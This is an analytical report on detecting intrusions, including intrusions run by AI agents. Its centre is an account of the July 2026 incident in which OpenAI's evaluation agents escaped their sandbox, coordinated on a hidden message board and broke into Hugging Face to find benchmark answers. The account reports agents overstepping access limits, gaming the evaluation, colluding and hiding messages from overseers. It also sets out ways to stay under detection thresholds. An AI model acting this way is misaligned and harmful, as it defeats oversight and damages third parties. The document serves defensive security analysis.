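More complex models may do better with richer telemetry. On THEIA, where most records included full program names and commands, Guerra and colleagues' own neural network had a precision of 61% and an F1 score only slightly below the list's. With a lower threshold, its F1 score rose to 0.62, far above the list's, and it still raised fewer false alarms. But they chose that threshold using the test results, which a company would not have in advance. On the other three datasets, the network had no clear advantage over simpler methods.

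A list of known program names is a very simple anomaly detector. It can catch a new attack if the intruder brings a program with an unfamiliar name, but it misses an attack that uses only programs already on the machine. Much of the published success of provenance detectors may depend on the intruders in the DARPA attacks having brought programs with unfamiliar names.

### Evidence from real companies

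Vendors have better data than researchers, because their products run on real networks during real attacks. *Security After Signatures* (Jones, 2026) describes three cases in which Darktrace, an anomaly-detection vendor, saw signs of an attack before the vulnerability it exploited became public. In the best known, intruders attacked a Darktrace customer through a flaw in Trimble's Cityworks software (CVE-2025-0994 in the public list of known vulnerabilities). According to Jones, signs of the attack were visible at least 18 days before disclosure, and related anomalies appeared 40 to 50 days earlier. In the other two cases, which involved software from Apache and Fortra, signs appeared 20 and 7 days before disclosure.

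If Darktrace linked the activity to the right flaw, these cases show that an attack through an unknown vulnerability can leave unusual traces early enough to be useful. That fits the idea that intruders use familiar methods once they are inside. But Darktrace chose the cases and connected the anomalies to the vulnerability afterwards. Jones doesn't say how many customers were attacked through the same flaws without any sign in Darktrace's records, so the cases can't be used to calculate recall.

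They can't provide a precision figure either. If a healthy network produces a certain kind of weak anomaly on 2% of days, there is a 30% chance of at least one in any 18-day period and a 64% chance in 50 days. Someone who looks back after a disclosure will therefore often find such an anomaly even where there was no attack. A group of related anomalies is stronger evidence, and Jones describes such groups, but doesn't say how often they occur on healthy networks. It is also unclear from the account whether the customer received an alarm at the time and acted on it, and an alarm is of little use if it is one of several thousand that week.

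A better study would take all the customers attacked through a given flaw and count how many had, before the flaw was disclosed, an alarm serious enough to investigate. It would also count alarms of the same severity at similar customers that were not attacked.

Independent product tests don't rely on hand-picked successes. The best known are MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, in which testers imitate the methods of known attack groups against many vendors' products. Since 2024, MITRE has also included harmless activity to count false alarms, which makes it harder for a vendor to do well by flagging everything. But the testers use techniques that ATT&CK already describes, and MITRE announces in advance which groups they will imitate. A good result is therefore evidence that a product can detect known techniques, perhaps in a new order. It is much weaker evidence that the product can detect new techniques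 or work well during an ordinary week on a busy network.

### Valid accounts and ordinary tools

Some of the hardest attacks to detect contain nothing new. An intruder with a valid password and ordinary tools looks like a legitimate user. Even the mining attack that Xiao and colleagues studied, which affected more than 2,000 cloud machines, began with a weak database password and a standard database feature that runs commands. NodLink detected it because the intruders later used encoded commands, which they could have avoided.

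Jones describes a case with even less to notice, in which intruders stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat tool that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. They used the tokens to export large amounts of data through the normal interface, without malware. Each request used a valid token for an application the customer had approved. A baseline of Drift's usual data volume or destinations might have exposed the theft, but only at companies that recorded what the application read and where the data went. If the intruders had copied the records at Drift's usual pace and from its usual network addresses, their activity would have barely differed from that baseline.

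## What do intrusions run by AI agents look like in the logs?

Intrusions run by AI agents mostly look like other intrusions in the logs, but faster and busier. In the published cases, the agents used known techniques, often with stolen but valid credentials. Their steps followed an unusual pattern, such as dozens of calls in under a second, or a new method seconds after the last one failed. Harmless software often behaves the same way, and a patient attacker could avoid much of this pattern.

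### The CyberStrikeAI intrusion

Elastic's *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* (November 2026) describes an intrusion run with CyberStrikeAI, a harness made for attacking computer systems. The CloudTrail record covers 16 days and involves four AWS accounts (separate environments with their own resources) and eight identities (people or programs that can make calls in an account).

The 56 calls came 2.5 milliseconds apart on average. That is too fast for a person to type them or for a language model to choose each one, because a model usually needs at least a few hundred milliseconds to produce a short answer. The model probably picked a tool or wrote a script, which then sent the calls. If so, the log shows the result of one decision, and an ordinary script could have left the same 56 entries.

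The burst took up about a ten-millionth of the 16 days, and the rest may be harder for a detector to handle. A detector that analyzes each identity separately gets, on average, an eighth of the intruder's activity. An analyst who looks up an account's alarms from the past 48 hours, as Elastic suggests for stolen secrets, covers two of the 16 days. If a detector keeps learning from the previous 21 days, the intruder's activity could be in most of its baseline by the end.

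Elastic built two detections for this intrusion. It already had a rule, *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, for bursts of calls that list or describe what an account contains. The published rule raises an alarm when one identity makes more than five different calls of this kind within 10 seconds through AWS's command-line program. A burst of 56 such calls would far exceed that limit, but a script that contacts AWS through a programming library instead would not set off the rule.

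The alarm has low severity and a risk score of 21, less than half the score for a first-time secret read. That is reasonable, because plenty of harmless software sets it off. Elastic mentions security scanners, compliance inventory scripts, and Terraform, which sets up cloud resources from configuration files. It advises analysts to check whether the identity belongs to documented automation and whether the account has other alarms, such as for lateral movement. In a busy SOC, analysts would probably look at this alarm only if software linked it to a more serious one.

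### Other documented cases

On May 10, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an intrusion that began with a vulnerability in Marimo, software for writing and running Python code in a web browser. A language-model agent carried out the steps after entry. According to Sysdig, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the agent took two cloud credentials from the machine and used them to fetch a login key from AWS Secrets Manager. It used the key to log in to a gateway server, where it copied a whole internal database in eight short sessions. Reading the stored key is the same step as in the billing example, and any of the rules for unusual reads might have flagged it.

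Unit 42, the research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a much broader intrusion in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. The intrusion was part of a ransomware attack. A person set the goals and made the important decisions, and agents did the rest. The agents got in through a public interface, mapped the victim company's internal services, and searched its source code for passwords and access tokens. One of those tokens let them into the company's secrets store, where they found administrator credentials. They also stole cloud keys through the system that builds the company's software, then used the keys to run AI models at the company's expense.

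The agents tried to hide backdoors in the company's Terraform files, but the code repository's strict rules on who could change them blocked the attempt. The attacker also had the agents leave an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses.

Unit 42 doesn't disclose who first noticed the intrusion, or how. It learned about the agents partly from the attacker, who described them during ransom negotiations. The attacker had reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also found text files that agents had used to pass information to each other, and parallel calls to several AI models.

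*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign, named ARTEX-Harvester, that hit more than a dozen organisations. McCarthy and Ramati, who work for Wiz, another cloud security company, linked the attacks to one another with varying confidence. ARTEX is a free attack harness with hundreds of modified copies, which means many unrelated attackers use it. The ARTEX-Harvester attacks tried stolen cloud keys, public sign-up pages, password resets and open file storage in parallel.

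The attack succeeded in one organisation, where the attacker used stolen credentials for the code repositories to reach the cloud environment and its secrets. At the same time, the attacker used a token stolen from an application to start a new program with access to everything on the machine it ran on. That program collected the tokens of other software there, and one of them gave the attacker administrator rights over the whole cluster. The attacker's programs had names beginning with "pentest", short for penetration test. The harness numbered its tasks in order and continued the numbering from one victim to the next, which helped Wiz link the attacks.

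Amazon observed one agent's intrusion from the start because the agent had targeted a decoy. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that the decoy posed as a server that offers tools to AI models. The agent asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading it, identified the one that returned cloud credentials. Within ten seconds it had tested the fake credentials and opened a second connection. It then set up scheduled jobs to keep its access, and listed storage, users and other cloud resources.

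The table compares these cases with two others. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an earlier attack that Sysdig observed on AWS. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* covers an attack on Taiwan's government in which agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records.

| Case | Date | What the AI did | Time taken | Who noticed, and by what sign |
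|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS customer | November 28, 2025 | Assisted the intruder | 8 minutes to administrator access | Sysdig's researchers |
| Marimo | May 10, 2026 | The steps after entry | Under an hour | Sysdig's researchers |
| Taiwan's government | July 2026 | Nearly everything | About four days | Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack |
| Ransomware attack | Not disclosed | The steps, but not the main decisions | Under 10 hours | Not disclosed |
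| ARTEX-Harvester | October–November 2026 | Ran attempts on many targets in parallel | About three weeks for the campaign | Wiz, from general detection rules and the harness's labels |
| CyberStrikeAI | Published November 2026 | Ran the intrusion | 16 days | Elastic traced it in CloudTrail |
| Amazon's decoy | Published December 2026 | Almost everything | 12.7 minutes | Amazon, because the agent used a decoy |

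The times are hard to compare because some cover one stage of an attack and others a whole campaign, but they show that "machine speed" can mean minutes or weeks. An agent may finish each step quickly and still stay in a network for a long time.

Two more cases show how varied the targets are. The security company Acronis described BOSSAI, an attack system in which one operator used 12 agents. The system exposed emergency records and also targeted universities and financial firms, according to *One Hacker Used 12 AI Agents to Target Taiwan's Emergency Services* (Cerrudo, 2026). In September, an agent scanned a Spanish firm for vulnerabilities and then accessed its files and data, according to *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The investigation was still going on when the article was published.

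### Bursts and parallel attempts

The agent at Amazon's decoy took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds. That pace is more typical of a model that waits for each result before choosing the next step. Bursts like the 56 calls probably come from scripts and tools that the model starts. Inventory programs, scanners and deployment software also produce such bursts every day.

Ordinary criminal scripts can also use stolen keys within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a script that stole 53 sets of fake AWS credentials from decoys over six days and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. Such fast use of a key is therefore good evidence that it was stolen, but doesn't show that an agent was involved.

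A cautious attacker can easily avoid a burst alarm by spacing out the calls. Waiting 2.5 seconds between calls would keep an identity below Elastic's limit of five different calls in 10 seconds. The 56 calls would then take about two minutes and 20 seconds, a very short time in a 16-day intrusion. A detector could use a longer window, but then it would flag more of the company's own software.

Parallel attempts from many network addresses are harder to interpret. In the Marimo case, the intruder sent 12 calls from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, using a Cloudflare service that runs small programs on its network. No address made more than two calls, so a rule that counts calls per address would not be triggered. ARTEX-Harvester used more than 220 addresses against one target, many of them from services that route traffic through home internet connections. Blocking an address after an attack does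 little good if the attacker no longer needs it.

Counting calls by credential works better. If the 12 Marimo calls all used the two stolen credentials, at least one of them was used for six or more. It would also have appeared at several addresses within seconds, which is unusual for a program that normally runs on one machine. But some cloud programs run on many machines, and a company's proxy service can give one employee a series of addresses. A team would need a baseline for each credential to tell these cases from an intrusion.

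An attacker could instead use one plausible address and try one route at a time. This would look more normal, but the attack would take longer, and the company could stop it by blocking that address. Attackers who target many organisations at once have less reason to work this way, because they can succeed even if they fail to break into most of them.

### Failures and quick changes of plan

An attacker who tries many routes fails many times. In a campaign that Unit 42 studied, the attacker combined manual work with a general-purpose harness called Hermes. According to IT Brew, the campaign had more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes (less than 1%), though the true number may be higher. Each target logs only the failed attempts against it, so a single company may have little to notice.

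Unit 42 recommends looking for rapid switches between refused and successful web requests, and for several logins in parallel. But a scheduled job with an expired password can also produce hundreds of refused requests, then a successful one when someone updates the password. Vulnerability scanners' requests fail constantly too, because most of what they test for isn't there.

Failures may become a weaker sign of an intrusion run by an AI agent as models improve. The agent at Amazon's decoy made no syntax errors in its 94 actions. An agent can also reduce refused calls by checking a credential's permissions before using it, although that check may leave its own log entry.

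How an intruder responds to a failure may reveal more than the failure itself. An ordinary script usually repeats a refused call or stops, while an agent can read the error message and try something different. When the Hermes agent's first attacks failed, it looked for other known vulnerabilities. According to the security vendor ShieldCortex, the agent surveyed about ten families of products, searched GitHub for published attack code, and chose more valuable targets. The search happened outside the victim's systems, so the victim's log would show only a pause followed by a new kind of request.

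Inside a company, the logs might show a refused attempt to read a file, followed a few seconds later by a search for another account with access to it. A coding agent that an employee has asked to fix a broken program may do the same, and so do engineers, though more slowly. An attacker could add pauses, or practise on a private copy of the software so that the failures happen there. But an agent that doesn't react to errors loses much of its advantage over a script, so attackers probably can't eliminate this behaviour completely.

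### New tools and leftover notes

Agents can write new tools for each intrusion, which makes signatures based on file contents less useful. In the ransomware case, Unit 42 found custom scripts that it judged with high confidence to be AI-generated. A rewritten script still has to start, read files and contact other machines, so a rule about those actions can catch it.

Not all agents rebuild their tools, though. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns whose agents used standard tools but still left distinct traces. A cautious attacker could also avoid rebuilt tools by using only programs already on the machine. Employees' coding assistants write throwaway scripts all day, so an unfamiliar script on a developer's laptop is weak evidence of an intrusion. It is much stronger evidence on a database server that has run the same five programs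 for a year.

Attackers can also delete the notes and other files that agents leave behind, or keep them on their own machines. Unit 42 lists structured text files, folders in matching pairs, and the temporary files that Python creates when it runs code. Labels such as "pentest" are even easier to remove, and real penetration testers use them too, so a team that often hires testers may be used to ignoring them.

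Companies' growing use of AI makes most of these traits less informative. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alarms rose 685% from February to June 2026 and that 94.1% of them were noise.

### Do the existing rules still work?

Some investigators think that known techniques remain detectable when agents carry them out faster. The best evidence is ARTEX-Harvester. McCarthy and Ramati call such attacks "far from stealthy" and report that Wiz's rules flagged the activity without looking for a particular harness. Wiz's software on the cluster detected the new program with excessive access and the scripts searching for cloud credentials. Unit 42's ransomware case also fits this view, because the attacker needed no unknown vulnerability and used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, each of which gave the company another chance to detect the intrusion.

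Other sources emphasise speed and volume. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls machine-speed intrusions a new paradigm. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says agents can run full intrusions in minutes, and that the company tracked 26 such attackers or attacks in 30 days. In the Marimo case, the intruder copied the database in less than two minutes. An alarm based on CloudTrail can easily take ten minutes, because the log arrives late and searches run only at intervals.

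Part of the claimed speedup depends on how the human teams' time is counted. Unit 42 estimates that its ransomware case, which took under 10 hours, would have taken human teams about two weeks. If that means ten eight-hour days, the agents were about eight times as fast in hours worked, but more than 30 times as fast by the calendar. Much of the gain would then come from working without breaks. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a similar case from the security company Sygnia, in which a lone attacker took 72 hours to do what would normally take weeks. That still gives a SOC several shifts in which to notice the attack.

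The evidence supports the first view on whether a rule will raise an alarm, except for rules that count events per address or match a file's exact contents. The evidence that the alarm will help is much weaker. Wiz's software detected the intruder on the cluster, but the intruder still became the cluster's administrator. The claim that the rules worked also comes from the company that sells them.

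The number of attacks can overload defenders even when detection rules work well and each attack is easy to recognise. An agent that fails at a hundred attempts and succeeds at one may set off dozens of correct alarms about the failures, and an analyst has to find the one that matters. Incident responders have a similar problem. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine companies that had disclosed incidents in October, which Wiz links to a trend in attacks by agents. By late November, McCarthy and Ramati had counted 20 more related incidents, and requests to Wiz's response team had tripled.

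### The cases nobody detected

Published cases include only intrusions that somebody detected, so they probably make agents look noisier than they are. Suppose, hypothetically, that agents carry out 100 intrusions, half of them noisy and half quiet. If companies detect 80% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, they find 40 noisy intrusions and 5 quiet ones. Investigators then have to recognise that an agent was involved. If they do so in half of the detected noisy cases and a fifth of the detected quiet ones, the published record has 20 noisy intrusions and one quiet one.

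Several of the real cases became visible through the attackers' carelessness. According to ShieldCortex, Unit 42 learned so much about the Hermes campaign because the agent started a file server in its own home directory and exposed its tools. ARTEX came with a control page that was open to the internet by default, often with the original password, and the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 1,400 of these pages. An attacker who closes that page and changes the labels will be much harder to study.

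Even a disclosed case may add little to what defenders know. By early November, Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack had also reported incidents, which Wiz added to its list, but none of the three had yet shared the intruders' methods or technical traces. The activity at Brev lasted from October 4 to 20, about as long as the CyberStrikeAI intrusion.

Decoys provide a somewhat different sample of intrusions, because an agent that uses a fake credential sets off an alarm however slowly it works. Amazon's network has tens of thousands of decoy sensors, but those on the open internet mostly attract attackers who search widely. An agent sent to attack one particular company may never come across them. Companies could estimate how many quiet intrusions they miss by hiring testers to run careful agents inside their networks and counting how many they detect.

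## What did the alarms do in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

Hugging Face's detector linked signs of the intrusion and flagged a compromise, but according to two summaries of the company's technical timeline, the alarm's severity stayed too low. OpenAI, whose agents were the intruders, had four warnings between late May and 19 July. It repaired a server after the third and stopped the evaluation only after the fourth, almost six days after the agents' last recorded action in the attack.

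### How a test became an intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent has to write an attack that exploits it. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work, to measure the most the models could do. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks remain unsolved by any model, and some may be impossible. Agents looked for the answers instead, and inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

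The test environment had no direct connection to the internet. Agents could install software through Artifactory, a server that holds copies of public software packages, and on 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in it to get out. The next day they took over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as their base for the attack on Hugging Face.

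About 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they coordinated through a message board they had set up inside Artifactory. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluator METR and a Redwood Research contractor, calls the board "unsanctioned".

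The board let agents divide the work. On 10 July one agent found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them. On 11 July an agent made Hugging Face's systems disclose secrets, and agents in other test runs then copied the method or reused the stolen credentials. A detector at OpenAI that examined one agent at a time would have analyzed only a fragment of the attack each time.

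Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the company's timeline of 27 July, covers about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, according to the extracts in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. A summary by an IT company, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, gives the number for each day:

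| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up a command channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in, taking over clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials, reaching source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

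The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. From the start of that Saturday, they took an action every 18 seconds on average. Some of these actions were commands that never touched Hugging Face's systems, so its detector couldn't have picked them up. The company reconstructed the actions from the intruders' own logs. Few victims ever get such logs, but Hugging Face retrieved them from the Modal application while fighting off the attack.

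### The traces of each step

The published accounts describe the attack in much more detail than they describe the alarms, so the last column of this table lists the traces each step would normally leave. Hugging Face's detector may have picked up only some of them. The times are in UTC and come from OpenAI and noze.

| Time | Step | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents collect 14 leaked user tokens and check that they work | Valid tokens in use from unfamiliar addresses |
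| 11 July, 04:38 | A dataset makes a worker return its own settings, including secrets | A worker reading a local system file |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Another dataset runs a command on a worker | An unfamiliar process on the worker |
| 11 July, 19:53 | Agents start a container with access to a machine's whole disk | An entry in the cluster's control log |
| 11 July, 21:23 | A captured machine joins the company's private network | A new device in the network's records |
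| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents use a shared credential to become administrator on several clusters | Administrator activity on several clusters at once |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code | Unusual downloads from the code repositories |

A worker here is a program that processes the datasets users upload. A dataset's configuration can specify where its data is. In the first break-in, the configuration pointed to a file on the worker itself, and the worker opened the file and returned it as if it were data. The intruders did not need to run any code on the worker to do this.

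*Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's summary for the security-testing company SecureLayer7, describes an earlier and more obvious attempt. The agents used a dataset that directed the worker to contact the address where cloud machines get their credentials. The software blocked the request because the address was not on its list of permitted ones. The list applied only to remote addresses, so the agents switched to local files. The blocked request may have left an error in the application log, but errors from broken configurations must be common on a site where anyone can upload a dataset.

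The early signs of the attack were too weak to get anyone's attention. In its discussion of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report for heads of security, SANS describes the reconnaissance as a series of low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Linking the probes might have revealed a pattern without raising an alert for every harmless mistake.

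The command that ran at 16:07 was easier to detect, because a provenance detector looks for this kind of new process. The intruders then installed a script on the captured workers that fetched new instructions every five seconds. Requests at such regular intervals are a well-known sign that an intruder controls a machine. But the script fetched its instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face, and workers there handle datasets all day. A detector that compared the sites each worker contacted with its usual ones would have found nothing new to flag, although one that tracked the timing of requests might have flagged the script.

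The agents also passed instructions through public services. On one, which records web requests, they used more than 100 addresses once each. A rule that counts requests per address would have missed this, and so would a list of suspicious domains, because these services have excellent reputations, as noze notes.

By Saturday evening the traces were stronger. The intruders spread to eleven machines using a container that could read a machine's whole disk, which ordinary software seldom needs. They also found a credential belonging to the system that gives staff access to the clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly given this credential administrator rights on several clusters, and Hatagale reports that the intruders became administrator on two of them within one second. A person could hardly do that by hand, but an access system might do it routinely. To detect the misuse, an alarm would probably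 have had to check where the credential was being used, as well as which credential it was.

The two summaries differ on what the intruders did with the private network. Hatagale counts 181 enrolments, meaning that the intruders added devices to the network 181 times. According to noze, they could reach 181 devices that were already enrolled. Adding devices 181 times would be a glaring anomaly in the network's records, while gaining access to existing devices might appear there as a single new device.

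The intruders didn't break anything, so they avoided the outages and customer complaints that can reveal an attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud as a dry run, which checks whether the cloud would allow the call but doesn't carry it out. Dry runs can still leave log entries, and dozens of them from a dataset worker would be strange.

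OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. By Hatagale's count, only 56 of the recovered actions, or 0.3%, copied data out. Most of the rest failed or led nowhere. Hugging Face describes the successful path as hidden in the noise of thousands of failed ones, in passages of its timeline reproduced in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

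### A linked alarm with a low severity

Hugging Face's detector worked much like other companies' triage pipelines. According to Hugging Face, a language model picked out suspicious signals from the security telemetry, and the system detected the compromise by linking them. The sources of these signals included the SIEM and software that watches running programs.

Two summaries of the same timeline differ on what happened next. According to Hatagale, the system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alarm's severity or page the on-call team, which delayed the response. According to noze, the severity also stayed too low, but because the system had not correlated the signals, so nobody had a complete picture during the attack. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's statement of 16 July, which attributes the discovery to correlation. Both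 could be partly right if the system linked the signals late. The timeline lists quick correlation across systems among the priorities for defenders, which suggests that speed was at least part of the problem.

A system can recognise an attack and still give it a low severity, because the two steps are often separate. Suppose the software gives a case made of linked alarms the highest score of any alarm in it, and pages someone if the case scores at least 75 out of 100. Five alarms that score 47 each would then produce a case that scores 47, and the software would page nobody. If each alarm after the first added 10 points, the same case would score 87 and the software would page someone. Hugging Face's disclosure does not explain how its system calculated severity, so this is only one possible explanation for the failure.

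The disclosure and the two summaries also don't give the time of the first alarm or when someone first read it. The best indication of when the team responded is in noze's summary, which places the last recovered action, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut the intruders' network access. That action came almost 58 hours after the first secrets leaked and 46 hours after the first command ran. The published times fit two explanations: either the detector flagged the compromise on Saturday afternoon and the team took up to two days to respond, or the detector was slow, flagging it only on Monday morning, and the team responded quickly.

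Hugging Face says it has since improved its detection so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders broke in on a Saturday, which may be why it mentions the day. But faster paging helps only if the system rates the next such attack as high-severity, and the disclosure doesn't describe any change to how the system assigns severity.

Knowing how many false alarms the detector raises would help settle whether the low severity was a mistake. If it links signals into 30 suspicious but harmless cases in an ordinary weekend, paging someone for each would mean a call about every hour and a half, and the on-call engineer would soon stop taking them seriously. A cautious severity setting would then be reasonable, even though it failed here. If the detector flags only one such case a month, there was little reason not to page. The attack shows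 that a detector built around a language model can catch a real intrusion by agents, but Hugging Face's disclosure includes no false-positive rate, precision or count of past alarms, so readers can't judge how good the detector is.

### OpenAI's four warnings

OpenAI had a better chance to stop the attack because its agents had been misusing Artifactory for weeks. OpenAI's technical report describes one sighting by staff and three alarms.

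On 12 May, agents began using Artifactory as a message board, when one that lacked a file for its task wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" They did not need to break in, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential and the server accepted their files. By 26 May, agents were also using a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access.

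OpenAI does not say what the team did about the observation. In early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered, so the observation probably never reached them. The team may have regarded it as a quirk of the model. An agent asking another agent for a file looks more like a research finding than a break-in, and a research team has no particular reason to report a research finding to security.

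The second warning was an ordinary security alarm. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two accounts. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network addresses for running services. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

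The detector worked and the triage was accurate, but the result was still wrong. OpenAI does not give the reason for the advice. A likely one is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so the test seemed to explain the alarm. Analysts close benign triggers from hired testers for the same reason. But the test explained only why an agent would scan something, not why it was scanning OpenAI's own network or using a package server to get there. The agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

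The third warning came because the agents overloaded the Artifactory server, which stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring systems raised an alarm on 5 July. While restoring the server, responders found an unauthorised account and plug-ins that could run commands, and concluded that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. This time they acted within hours. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, brought up a rebuilt server early on 6 July and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer.

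This alarm led to action and the port sweep did not, perhaps because an outage is hard to ignore. But the responders treated the problem as a flaw in a server. They closed the routes that the agents had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again. They soon had a new message board too, with messages hidden in folder names. The agents still had 198 tasks that no model could solve, which made up 22% of all tasks and 93% of those discussed on the board.

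Other traces might have prompted a second look. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI's report mentions no alarm between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes both events and the entire attack on Hugging Face.

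OpenAI did not make the connection even after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. The disclosure described thousands of actions by AI agents in short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

The fourth warning came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual identity calls (cloud requests concerning accounts and permissions) from Artifactory's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and took full control of a machine outside their container. At 17:34 they solved their evaluation task.

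The hour may have contributed to the delay, since the alarm came at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. All three of OpenAI's alarms fell on a weekend. OpenAI does not explain why this one led to a shutdown, but identity calls by a package server are hard to dismiss as part of a test. The responders could also compare it with a compromise of the same server two weeks earlier.

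The alarm concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems and led to Hugging Face by luck. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. The two companies identified the intruder by comparing their findings, a week after the attack had ended.

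Staff could have acted on three of the four warnings if they had understood them. In May and June, people at OpenAI knew about the message board, and in July the company found an administrator-level break-in. A more sensitive detector would have added little. No one person had all of these facts and the authority to keep the evaluation switched off.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After the attack, Hugging Face needed to know what the intruders had done and which credentials they had taken. One person reading the record at one minute per action would have needed about 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The company used analysis agents built on language models, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from distractions. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

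Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with frontier models that it used through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests full of real attack commands and stolen data. According to the summaries, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Such safeguards have difficulty distinguishing investigators from criminals, because an investigator who asks what a malicious program does sends the same text as a criminal who wants to improve it. The refusals affected only the investigation. Triage in the detector had evidently worked, perhaps because a summary of suspicious events looks less dangerous than a working attack program.

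Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. The disclosure doesn't give the amount of time lost, but it recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it. This is sensible advice for large companies, but a small one may not have the hardware and would have to arrange access with a provider in advance.

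Much of the evidence was unreadable at first. The intruders had cut their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with an operation called XOR, which combines each bit of the data with a bit of a key:

0110 XOR 1010 = 1100

1100 XOR 1010 = 0110

Anyone with the key, here 1010, can undo the scrambling by applying it again. Without the key, a search for passwords in the logs finds nothing, because the scrambled passwords no longer look like passwords. GLM-5.2 worked out the method and recovered the key, which the agents had left scattered through their logs.

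After decoding the data, the investigators had about four times as many stolen secrets as a plain search had found. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the plain search, the intruders could have used one of the others to get back in. The intruders had carelessly left the key in their logs, and the logs where Hugging Face could retrieve them. A more careful attacker might avoid both mistakes, and the victim's safest course would then be to replace every credential that the captured machines could reach.

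The record also contained a lot of irrelevant material. SANS describes more than 17,000 events mixed with agents' monologues and with benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a machine. A human or AI analyst could easily mistake the benchmark code for real malware.

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include an error rate for its analysis agents, and language models that investigate alarms have made serious mistakes in tests. But other evidence supports some of the main conclusions. The company matched the intruders' actions to its own platform logs. According to noze, network records rule out a bulk copy of the internal database that the intruders read, and the published software packages still match their expected digital fingerprints. The list of stolen credentials is harder to check, because it would omit any secret that the analysis agents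 failed to decode.

### Matching rules to the attack afterwards

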